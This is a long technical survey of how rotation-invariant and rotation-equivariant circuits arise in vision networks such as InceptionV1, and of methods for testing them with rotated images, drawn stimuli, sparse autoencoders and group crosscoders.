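Olah and colleagues classify rotation circuits by whether the inputs, the outputs or both come in rotated copies. In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, the inputs have no orientation, but their spatial arrangement gives the outputs one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes an example with fifteen output units in layer mixed3a. Each unit responds to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, which often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background.

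The weights suggest that these detectors do not inherit their orientation from earlier oriented units. For every detector, the strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into the same two clusters, which NMF recovers as two mixtures of channels. Schubert and colleagues tested the mixtures on drawn patterns and found that one responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of the pattern's angle. One input, unit 181 in conv2d2, does have a spatial structure of its own, but its weights match those of a plain high-frequency input.

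The detectors differ in where they place the two mixtures. In a simplified version, a detector for fine detail on the left applies a 3 × 3 grid of weights to the high-frequency mixture, with 1, 2, 1 down the left column, zeros down the middle, and −1, −2, −1 down the right. It applies the same grid with the signs reversed to the low-frequency mixture. Rotating both grids 90° clockwise gives a detector for fine detail at the top.

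An equivariant-to-invariant circuit removes orientation. For example, InceptionV1 combines green-purple contrast detectors at many angles into centre-surround detectors, which respond to one colour in the middle and the other around it. Olah and colleagues observe that the weight pattern is the transpose of the pattern in circuits that create orientation. This follows from their rule that weights turn together with the units they connect. Weights from an input without orientation form a single row of grids, each turned to match its output, while weights into an output without orientation form a single column, each turned to match its input. Transposing swaps rows and columns, so it converts one arrangement into the other.

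Transposing a convolution also reverses the direction of each offset. A contrast detector for purple on the left and green on the right could get its orientation from green detectors on its right. In the transposed circuit, the contrast detector excites a unit on its right, where the green is. The contrast detector is therefore to the left of that unit. The same holds at every other angle, so a ring of contrast detectors excites the unit, each with green towards the centre and purple away from it. The unit responds to a green spot surrounded by purple and has no preferred angle. With the signs reversed, it would respond to a purple spot surrounded by green, and InceptionV1 has units of both kinds.

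The tiny circle detector and the diverging-line detector in conv2d2 also fit this scheme, except that their inputs are complex Gabor units, whose angles repeat every 180°.

Some circuits produce invariance to only some rotations. Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries between objects. Its weights from high-low frequency detectors are positive and similar in size whether the detector prefers fine detail on the left or on the right. Rotating the boundary by 180 degrees changes the unit's response little, but rotating it by 90 degrees changes it a lot. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight take part in some form of boundary detection.

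Voss and colleagues use this boundary detector to show how expanded weights, which are multiplied through several layers, can mislead. At a given position, a high-frequency unit in conv2d2 excites the detector for fine detail on one side and inhibits the detector for fine detail on the other. When both detectors excite the boundary unit, the products of the weights along the two paths cancel. This makes high-frequency units two layers back appear to have no effect on the boundary detector, although their effect is strong. In the network itself, the ReLU between the layers prevents the cancellation, as it does when a network combines an edge filter with its reversed copy. Expanded weights can therefore hide circuits that merge opposite cases, the kind that researchers studying invariance want to find.

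Equivariant-to-equivariant circuits preserve orientation because both their inputs and their outputs rotate. For example, Olah and colleagues examine the weights from four early curve detectors, spaced 90° apart, to four later ones. Each later detector is excited by the early detector at its own orientation and inhibited by the one at the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the detector's orientation. The weights form 16 grids of 5 × 5, or 400 numbers. If the rule held exactly, four of the grids would determine the other twelve, leaving 100 free numbers. Olah and colleagues chose these eight units for their clean weights and even spacing, so most of the network's curve-to-curve weights are probably less regular.

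Colour-contrast detectors also connect to line detectors in this way. A difference in colour across the line excites a line detector, and a difference in colour along the line inhibits it. The circuit responds the same way to all hues, so it keeps the orientation of the contrast but not its colour.

### Mirrored pairs and the dog-head circuit

Rotated families become less common in InceptionV1's middle layers, and pairs of units that are left-right mirror images of each other become more common. Olah and colleagues found such pairs for dog snouts, S-shaped curves and a person beside an animal. The scarcity of upside-down animals in ImageNet probably explains the change.

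Some apparent curve detectors also detect particular objects. Unit 406 in mixed4a responds to upward-facing curves but also, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the unit is better described as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions.

The units that detect a person beside an animal have mirrored weights. Person detectors excite each unit on the side where it prefers the person and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. Flipping the weight grids horizontally turns the circuit for a person on the left into the circuit for a person on the right.

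The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers. In three of them, separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Their weights also depend on position. For example, the units for a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the correct side. Later units have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to heads facing either way. In these units, the two regions of positive weights extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs can meet at the same point.

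InceptionV1 mostly detects the arrangement of head parts for each direction separately before merging the two cases, as a circuit that pools rotated templates does. A simpler detector could cover both directions by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, but it would also respond to scrambled heads. The separation in InceptionV1 is incomplete because signals from some parts of the head also reach the later detectors by more direct routes.

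Mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In an idealised version, let L and R be the evidence for left-facing and right-facing heads. The merged response is then

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L) = |L − R|.

A clear head facing either way gives a strong response, but equal evidence for both gives zero.

Olah also reported a direct test of this circuit, in which the network misclassified animals facing right after the detector for right-facing heads with necks was removed. This supports the claim that the pathway affects the network's answers, whereas the weights alone show only that it could. However, the test concerns mirror images rather than rotation.

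### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Anyone who understands how a circuit works should be able to write its weights without copying them. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits* with a small Python program that set about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of artificial units across five layers, the last of which contains a family of curve detectors.

The hand-built network combines Gabor filters into detectors for rough lines, then combines those into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and those into detectors for larger curves. At each stage, a unit has positive weights from earlier detectors whose lines or curves lie along the tangents of its preferred shape. The program repeats each template at several angles, so a person needs to understand only about a fiftieth as much as if every unit had its own design.

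Cammarata and colleagues then tested both sets of detectors on drawn curves and found that the artificial detectors approximated InceptionV1's own across a range of radii and orientations. Colours and textures affected the artificial detectors more than the natural ones, which largely ignore them. The tangent rule thus accounts for much of the detectors' response to a curve's angle and size, but InceptionV1 needs other weights to recognise curves in photographs. Earlier tests with rotated photographs had confirmed that the natural detectors prefer different orientations.

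### Rotated families and unions in other networks

InceptionV1's first layer is messier than those of most other vision models, probably because the network predates training methods that improve learning in the early layers. Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. When they factorised the weights of the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again obtained a high-frequency and a low-frequency mixture. Similar mixtures appeared in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck, though the bottleneck might have helped to produce them in InceptionV1. The evidence for most other circuits was thinner, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues described their own observations across models as anecdotal.

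Vision transformers need another method, because self-attention changes the connections between patches from one image to the next. The *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) study first applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's responses as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It then estimated how much an earlier feature u affects a chosen output m through a later feature d:

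importance = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where u′ is the median response of the earlier feature. This method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients and so avoids running the network again for every connection.

In the transformer's second layer, the study found curve features that each prefer one angle and together cover the full circle. It also traced the circuit for a later feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and both lines and curves feed the later feature. InceptionV1 builds curves through a similar sequence. The result is evidence that rotated families also occur in a very different architecture, but it does not show a transformer merging the family into a rotation-invariant feature. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) also reports circuits in vision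 transformers that recognise particular classes, and uses them to steer the models' behaviour.

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) studies how a network can respond to an object regardless of its size. Each block in ResNet18 adds its input to the result of its own computation, channel by channel. The computed values depend on at least as large an area of the image as the input values do, so a channel's input can respond to a small version of a pattern while its computed part responds to a larger version. The sum responds to both sizes, which makes it another union over cases.

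For each channel, Longon generated one preferred image for the block's input and another for the computed part. A channel counted as scale invariant if enlarging the input's preferred image increased the computed part's response, and if the sum's responses to the two preferred images were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In block 2.1, 23 channels passed, and in block 3.1, 46 did, about 18% of the channels in each block. Two other blocks had six and two.

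Longon then replaced the responses of these channels with their averages and measured classification accuracy. Compared with replacing random channels, this reduced accuracy slightly but consistently more on enlarged photographs than on photographs at the original size. The study concerns scale, not rotation. Deeper units cover more of an image, which helps to explain why the two parts of the sum prefer different sizes, but greater depth alone does not rotate a pattern.

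### Gaps, mixed units and misleading weights

The families in InceptionV1 are incomplete. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles, partly because the layer also contains double-curve detectors, which respond to two orientations and help fill the gaps. Olah and colleagues also found missing members in other families, and units wired slightly differently from the rest of their family. Someone who assumes perfect symmetry and studies only one member could miss these exceptions. These irregularities also limit how exact any invariance can be, since a later unit that pools a family with a gap should respond less to patterns at the missing angles.

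Some units do not belong to a single family. One unit in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and its sign and size can't describe them all. The edge, line and curve families are easier to interpret, so they make good examples but may not be representative.

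Choosing the largest weights is risky too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters by writing out the direct connections between its inputs, internal features and outputs, about 331 million in all. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" to an output makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the outputs barely changed the model's performance.

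InceptionV1's expanded weights pass through a narrow layer, where unrelated connections have to share channels. A rotation circuit's symmetry gives some protection against false readings, because an accidental connection is unlikely to recur at every angle with its grid of weights rotated to match. Another check came from a network that Olah and colleagues trained with 16 enforced rotations of half its units. It learned several of the families they had found in InceptionV1. Neither check establishes what the many small weights do, and Voss and colleagues leave open how much of a unit's behaviour depends on them.

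## Testing one feature with rotated and drawn images

The weights show how a unit could respond to a rotated pattern, but investigators read only the largest weights, so they need to test the prediction. They rotate an image, run the network again and compare the unit's responses. But rotating a digital image also changes more than its angle, and a unit that reacts to one of those other changes can look sensitive to rotation when it isn't.

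### Rotating an image without adding false evidence

*Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out that quarter turns only change the pixels' indices and need no interpolation. They are therefore the cleanest test, because any change in a unit's response comes from the network and not from interpolation errors in the image.

At other angles, most of the new pixel positions fall between old ones, and the program has to estimate the brightness there. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. It gives 0.5 halfway between a white pixel (1) and a black one (0), so stripes one pixel wide can blur into an even grey. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which preserves contrast but makes straight edges jagged. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found that nearest-neighbour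 interpolation affected their networks' performance, so they used bilinear interpolation for all rotations.

No interpolation method is perfect, because a square grid can hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its sides. The diagonal stripes of a one-pixel checkerboard repeat every 1.41 pixels. A 45° turn would make them upright with the same spacing, but the finest upright stripes the grid can hold repeat every 2 pixels, so aliasing would produce false stripes about 3.4 pixels apart. To prevent this, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) blurs the image slightly before and after the turn. Even then, the paper puts the expected accuracy at no more than about 40 decibels, or an error of roughly 1% of the brightness range.

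Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) found the same limit in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*. Their method rotates each image to a standard angle before passing it to the network. This gives exact invariance for continuous images, but on pixel grids, interpolation artefacts make the choice of angle unstable, so invariance is no longer guaranteed. A tester can estimate the effect of interpolation by rotating an image and then rotating it back. Any change in the unit's response comes from interpolation alone, but it overstates the effect of a single rotation because the image has been interpolated twice.

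Rotation also leaves empty corners. Programs usually fill them with black, which adds straight, high-contrast edges that turn with the picture and that an edge detector responds to. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports similar results whether the program fills the corners with black or first places the whole image on a larger black canvas. That comparison concerns whole networks and turns of up to 30°, so it may not apply to a single edge detector near the border. Cropping the corners away makes the test change size as well as angle. The largest upright square inside a square turned by 45° is only 71% as wide, so enlarging it to the network's input size magnifies the content by 41%.

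A circular mask avoids both problems. Edixhoven and colleagues zeroed every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing. This keeps 79% of the area, and the rim looks the same at every angle. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, also softened the rim. In images 224 pixels wide, they left everything within 50 pixels of the centre unchanged, then faded the image to plain grey by 100 pixels from the centre.

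Rotated photographs can carry a trace of their angle that no mask removes. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid, which turns with the picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate the angle of rotated photographs and found that some of them relied on this grid. Woehrer tested one such network on rotated noise textures, which have no orientation of their own. If angles a quarter turn apart count as the same, 11% of estimates would fall within 5° of the true angle by chance. The network's estimates were that close for 13% of textures without a grid and 96% of heavily compressed ones. Saving each image as a JPEG again after rotation adds an upright grid over the old one, and on photographs treated this way the network's average error rose from 2.8° to 24.5°. The grid is less useful to a network trained to name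 objects, but saving the images again is an easy precaution.

Finally, rotating an image by exactly a quarter turn may not rotate the features inside the network exactly. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 2 and one pixel of zero padding, the filter's last step on a 224-pixel image stops before the padding on the far side. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) explains that such a layer uses the zeros only at the left and top, so rotating the image changes which sides of its content are next to them. *Mind the Pad* (2020) lists input widths that avoid this in common networks, such as 225. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small network designed to ignore quarter turns to tell an image from its rotated copy. It succeeded perfectly with images 32 pixels wide and failed with images 33 pixels wide.

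### Tuning curves from rotated photographs

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus, here its angle. To make one from photographs, an investigator collects images that excite the unit, rotates each in small steps, and records the response at every step. The pivot should be the centre of the unit's receptive field. A pattern 20 pixels from the pivot moves about 3.5 pixels for every 10° of rotation, and the response may fall because of this shift rather than the change in angle.

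Choosing images that excite the unit biases the test. They all excite it at their original angle, so the average response will tend to fall as the images rotate, even if some of them excited the unit for reasons unrelated to angle. Researchers can control for this by recording every unit in the suspected family on the same rotated images and plotting the responses together as a joint tuning curve. If the other units peak one after another at the expected angles, selection can't explain this pattern, because the images were not chosen to excite those units.

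A flat curve also needs a check, because the unit may respond to nearly everything. The table shows made-up responses to a pattern and to an unrelated texture, each at four angles.

| Unit | Pattern at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Texture at the same angles |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to rotation | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Member of a rotated family | 9, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fake (texture detector) | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 8, 8 |

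Fake family members are harder to detect because they do have a preferred angle, but for something other than the supposed pattern. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, found several in the image classifier AlexNet. They used the stimuli from recordings in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. These were 51 simple shapes, each at up to eight angles, for a total of 362 images. They fitted each unit's responses with a model that multiplies two bell curves, one for how sharply a piece of the outline bends and one for where around the shape it lies.

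Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer fitted this model well, with a correlation of 0.78, and appeared to detect a sharp point at the upper left. But the photographs that activated it most contained lines at one angle, with or without a point. It had responded to the pointed shapes because their long sides ran at that angle. Its shape selectivity also changed with position. When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre.

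When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units had correlations below 0.07, so the good fit was not due to chance. The unit's responses were systematic, but the model's explanation for them was wrong. In the third to fifth convolutional layers, the same method identified units that looked much more like invariant features. They responded to circular objects, and their fits were selective for curvature but allowed it at almost any position around the outline.

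Many units near the end of a classifier have rotation tuning curves with several peaks. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana in the image plane and found several peaks in most of the tuning curves from AlexNet's second-last layer. Neurons at a comparable stage of the monkey visual system usually have one peak, and only a small fraction are essentially invariant to orientation. We can't tell from rotated photographs alone whether a unit with several peaks merges a few orientations of an object or responds to different parts as they rotate into place.

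### Drawing the stimulus

An investigator can change the angle, curvature, colour or background of a drawing while holding the others fixed, whereas in photographs they vary together. For a curve detector, the natural choice is to draw arcs of varying angle and radius and map the unit's response to every combination. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used the same design, varying the angle of the boundary between fine and coarse detail and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each detector preferred a limited range of angles, and varying the ratio checked that this preference did not depend on one particular choice of frequencies.

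The stimulus also needs checking. Schubert and colleagues used textures made of perpendicular waves to test the two input mixtures that are largely insensitive to orientation. Such a texture looks different after a 45° turn, so even a perfectly invariant unit might respond to it a little differently.

For edge detectors, the usual drawing is a grating, a patch of parallel stripes. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested vision transformers with gratings at 36 angles, five stripe widths and four phases. They kept the stripes wide enough to avoid aliasing and combined the phases by taking the root of the mean squared response, a version of Adelson and Bergen's energy measure. They then subtracted the smallest value from each tuning curve r(θ) and calculated

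selectivity = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ).

In this formula, each response is an arrow pointing at twice the angle of the stripes, because stripes look the same after half a turn. The index is 1 if the unit responds at only one angle, and 0 if responses at perpendicular angles are equal, because their arrows cancel. To rule out chance, Mohan and colleagues shuffled the angle labels many times and counted a unit as selective only if an index that high had a probability below 5% under shuffling. For each shuffle they also picked the best of the five stripe widths, as in the real measurement.

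This index works well for finding oriented units, but it can miss near invariance. A response of 1 + cos 2θ varies between 0 and 2 and scores 0.5. A response of 100 + cos 2θ varies by only 1% either side of its average, but it also scores 0.5 because subtracting the minimum leaves the same curve. Studies of invariance should therefore also report the variation as a share of the average response. A low score doesn't always indicate invariance either, since a deep unit may score low simply because it doesn't respond to gratings.

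### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a single family of rotated features examined InceptionV1's curve detectors, whose wiring follows the tangents of a curve. It combined rotated photographs, drawn stimuli and hand labelling, so that a mistake in one test would show up as a disagreement with the others.

With rotated photographs, each of the ten units in mixed3b has a roughly Gaussian bump in its tuning curve around its preferred angle. As the image turns, one unit's response fades and another's grows, as expected of units that detect the same feature at different orientations rather than units that are invariant to rotation.

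The researchers varied the angle and curvature of the drawn arcs independently. The best of these simple drawings drove unit 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs. Plotted by angle and curvature, the responses form a triangle, because the unit responds to a wider range of angles when the curve is tighter. A tighter arc of the same length contains more directions that might match: an arc 60 pixels long covers 57° of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, but 115° with a radius of 30 pixels. A straight edge excites the unit weakly and only within a narrow band of angles.

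That weak response to edges could mean that the unit detects any shape with a suitably angled side, like the fake in AlexNet. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. The unit responded when either line matched a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest response rose at each stage. The unit therefore prefers the whole curve, although parts of the curve also have some effect. Changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference.

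To find out what usually excites unit 3b:379 in real photographs, which drawings can't show, one of the researchers labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The sample covered the unit's whole range of activation, with a fixed number of images from each band. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve (a curve more than 45° away from the unit's preferred angle). Images that strongly excited the unit were reliably curves, and opposing curves gave the most negative values before the ReLU.

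The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and most of those responses are weak. Counting images equally would give nearly all the weight to cases where the unit barely responds, so the researchers weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

The researchers attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They have some evidence of labelling errors, because tracing the response back to units in the previous layer revealed faint curves in many images that the labeller had passed over. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had also begun to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. Still, the labels come from one person and cover one unit. They support the claim that 3b:379 is a curve detector more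 firmly for strong responses than for weak ones.

The tests also revealed several imperfections in the curve detectors:

- The tuning curves show the gaps in the mixed3b family's coverage, which double-curve detectors only partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the same kind of drawn curves to show features that lie in the gaps and that no single unit represents.
- The echoes of the earlier curve units, in conv2d2 and mixed3a, appear as a second, smaller bump 180° from the main one. A test that covered only half the circle would miss them.
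- Tiny changes in angle or curvature, barely visible to a person, can move a response by several standard deviations. On the maps these jumps appear as thin wisps, and the researchers found similar behaviour as early as the Gabor filters in conv2d1.

The wisps show that smooth tuning curves can be misleading. Averaging over many photographs, or testing in steps of 10°, can produce a smooth bump even if the response to any one image changes erratically as the image is rotated. A claim that a unit is invariant to small rotations therefore needs measurements in fine steps, and curves for individual images as well as averages.

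### Whether the training images cause an orientation bias

A family can also have more or sharper detectors near some angles than near others. People and many animals distinguish small changes of angle best near vertical and horizontal. If an artificial network does the same, the cause might be its training photographs, which contain many vertical and horizontal edges, or the square pixel grid. Henderson and Serences separated these explanations by rotating the training set. They trained twelve copies of the classifier VGG-16 on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs: four on upright images, four on images turned 22.5° anticlockwise and four on images turned 45°. A circular mask removed the frame's vertical and horizontal edges. They also skipped the usual random mirror flips, which would have turned a 22.5° tilt to the left into one to the right.

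Henderson and Serences made the test images by filtering photographs to keep only detail near one angle, with 48 images for each of 180 angles. Before filtering, they rotated each photograph by a random amount so that the contrast and texture of upright scenes would not be linked to particular angles. For every layer, they estimated the Fisher information, which measures how well responses distinguish neighbouring angles. A unit contributes the squared slope of its tuning curve divided by the variance of its responses. If its average response rises from 10 to 14 over 4°, the slope is 1 per degree, and with a variance of 4 the unit contributes 0.25. At the peak of its tuning curve, the slope is zero, so the unit contributes nothing.

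In the networks trained on upright images, the middle and deep layers had the most information near vertical and horizontal. In the other networks, the peaks moved by 22.5° or 45°, to the angles most common in their training images. The units' preferred angles moved too, and the most sharply tuned units clustered at the common angles. The pixel grid is the same for every network, so it can't cause a bias that moves with the training images. The grid may add a small bias, since untrained networks also had a weak preference for vertical and horizontal in their late layers. At the deepest layer, though, the bias in a standard pretrained VGG-16 was more than five times as large as in the untrained networks.

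The information peaked a few degrees to either side of the common angles and dipped at those angles. This follows from the slope rule, because many narrowly tuned units have tuning curves that peak, and are therefore flat, at the common angles. The bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise found that the sensitivity of object-recognition networks matches the statistics of images. They also showed mathematically that gradient descent favours common features.

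If a rotated family has more detectors that respond near vertical than near a diagonal, their unweighted sum rises as an edge approaches vertical. A unit that pools these detectors then needs unequal weights to respond equally to edges at every orientation.

How early the bias begins is less certain, because the results depend on the stimulus. The first few layers of VGG-16 had little or no bias when tested with the filtered photographs, but many first-layer units preferred vertical or horizontal orientations when tested with fine gratings. Henderson and Serences suggest that the small receptive fields of early units make them insensitive to the coarse detail that dominates the filtered photographs.

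## Finding rotated copies of a feature automatically

Tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves examine one unit at a time, so they can only find features that have their own unit. A gap in a rotated family, like those among InceptionV1's ten curve detectors, might mean that the network has no detector for that angle, or that it represents the missing curve with a combination of units, none of which looks like a curve detector by itself. Since 2024, researchers have searched for such combinations automatically, and some of their methods also sort these combinations into rotated families.

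### Why a feature may have no unit of its own

Many units respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one proposed cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if features outnumber units, they can't each have their own unit. Some units must therefore respond to more than one feature.

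In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon.

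Suppose the first of these five directions lies along unit 1. The second feature then gives 0.31 on unit 1 and 0.95 on unit 2, so someone who tests only unit 1 sees a strong response to the first feature and weak responses, called interference, to its two neighbours. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.4 removes the interference from one neighbour, but two neighbours together give 0.62 and cause a false response. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. This is probably true of rotated copies of one detector, since a small image patch seldom contains curves at several angles.

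A layer with n units can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their results from toy models carries over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

A sparse autoencoder can find these directions. Let x be the list of responses of all the units at one image position. The encoder calculates a strength for each feature i, and the decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to reconstruct x:

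fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and c, and the directions d to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

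The penalty is lower for a dictionary that has an entry for each common combination of units. If a curve always excites two units at 0.71 each, a dictionary with one entry per unit needs a total strength of 1.41 to describe it, while an entry that points along both units equally needs only 1.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers. Gorton sampled responses from ten positions in each photograph, favoring positions with large responses because most positions show plain background and produce weak ones. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

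Gorton then tested the features with drawn arcs, as earlier researchers had tested single units. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps between those units' preferred angles, responding most strongly at angles where no unit did.

The autoencoder split one of mixed3b's double-curve detectors mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected the leftover feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the maximum response of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which supports this suspicion.

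Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples of what the features respond to, without a systematic count. A further test would be to remove a new curve feature and see whether later layers or the network's answers change.

### One continuous feature or many detectors

A curve's angle varies continuously, so the number of curve detectors in a dictionary may depend more on the dictionary than on the network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but autoencoders with more features reached a slightly lower loss by dividing it into shorter arcs.

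The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the features are unit vectors evenly spaced around the circle. A point in line with a feature needs a total strength of 1, while a point midway between two features needs 1/cos(half the spacing), which falls from 1.41 with four features to 1.01 with 24. The same formula describes the ripple in a sum of ReLU units. An autoencoder with spare capacity can therefore reduce its penalty by adding detectors at intermediate angles, even if the network itself has no separate features there. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the circle and the loss soon levelled off. They leave open which case real networks resemble.

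Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of division in a language model. For a continuous quantity such as the year, features had overlapping tuning curves that each covered a limited range. Reconstructing the quantity took many more features than it had dimensions, so a dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still split a continuous feature across many dictionary features.

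Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, re-examined InceptionV1's curve features using a dictionary whose entries are blocks of several directions. Their method keeps the few blocks with the strongest responses and lets the response vary freely within each one. A single block of up to 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. The length of its response indicates how strongly a curve is present, and the direction indicates the curve's angle, much as two edge filters give a gradient's magnitude and direction. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of sparse autoencoders.

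They also split the block's response to a turning curve into waves. A wave with one cycle per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, one with two cycles for 18% and one with three for 12%. As a control, they passed a pure one-cycle signal with added noise through the same block. The two- and three-cycle waves then accounted for only 0.04% each, so noise can't explain the extra waves. But a family of separate detectors with tuning curves narrower than a cosine would also produce them, so this result doesn't show whether the network has one continuous feature or many detectors.

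Each dictionary's design partly determines its result. An ordinary sparse autoencoder must split a circle of angles among several entries because each entry has only one direction. A block can hold the whole circle because its designers gave it enough dimensions, although nothing forced it to. The filled gaps are good evidence that mixed3b's responses distinguish curves at the missing angles, but weaker evidence for any particular number of detectors.

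### Group crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't indicate which features are rotated copies of one another, so someone has to sort them afterwards. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built the sorting into the training. The method adapts the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary research note. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for several layers or models. Gorton replaced the different layers with rotated versions of one image:

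1. Make 32 versions of a photograph, at 16 rotations 22.5° apart, each with and without a mirror flip.
2. Run all of them through InceptionV1 and record the responses in mixed3b.
3. Turn the response maps back, so that each position again matches the same point of the photograph. Choose ten positions inside a circular mask, favouring those with large responses to the original.
4. At each position, give the encoder only x₀, the response to the original photograph. It calculates the features' strengths, f(x₀) = ReLU(W x₀ + c).
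5. Train the decoder to predict the responses to all 32 versions from those strengths, with the same kind of loss as before.

Each feature's decoder direction is therefore 32 times as long as usual, with one block of numbers for each version of the image. Each block describes how the feature contributes to the layer's response after that rotation or flip.

For example, four edge detectors can be quarter turns of one another, with the light side on the left, top, right or bottom. An edge excites one of them, a thin light line excites two with opposite light sides, and a dot excites all four.

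| Pattern | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Line | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Dot | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

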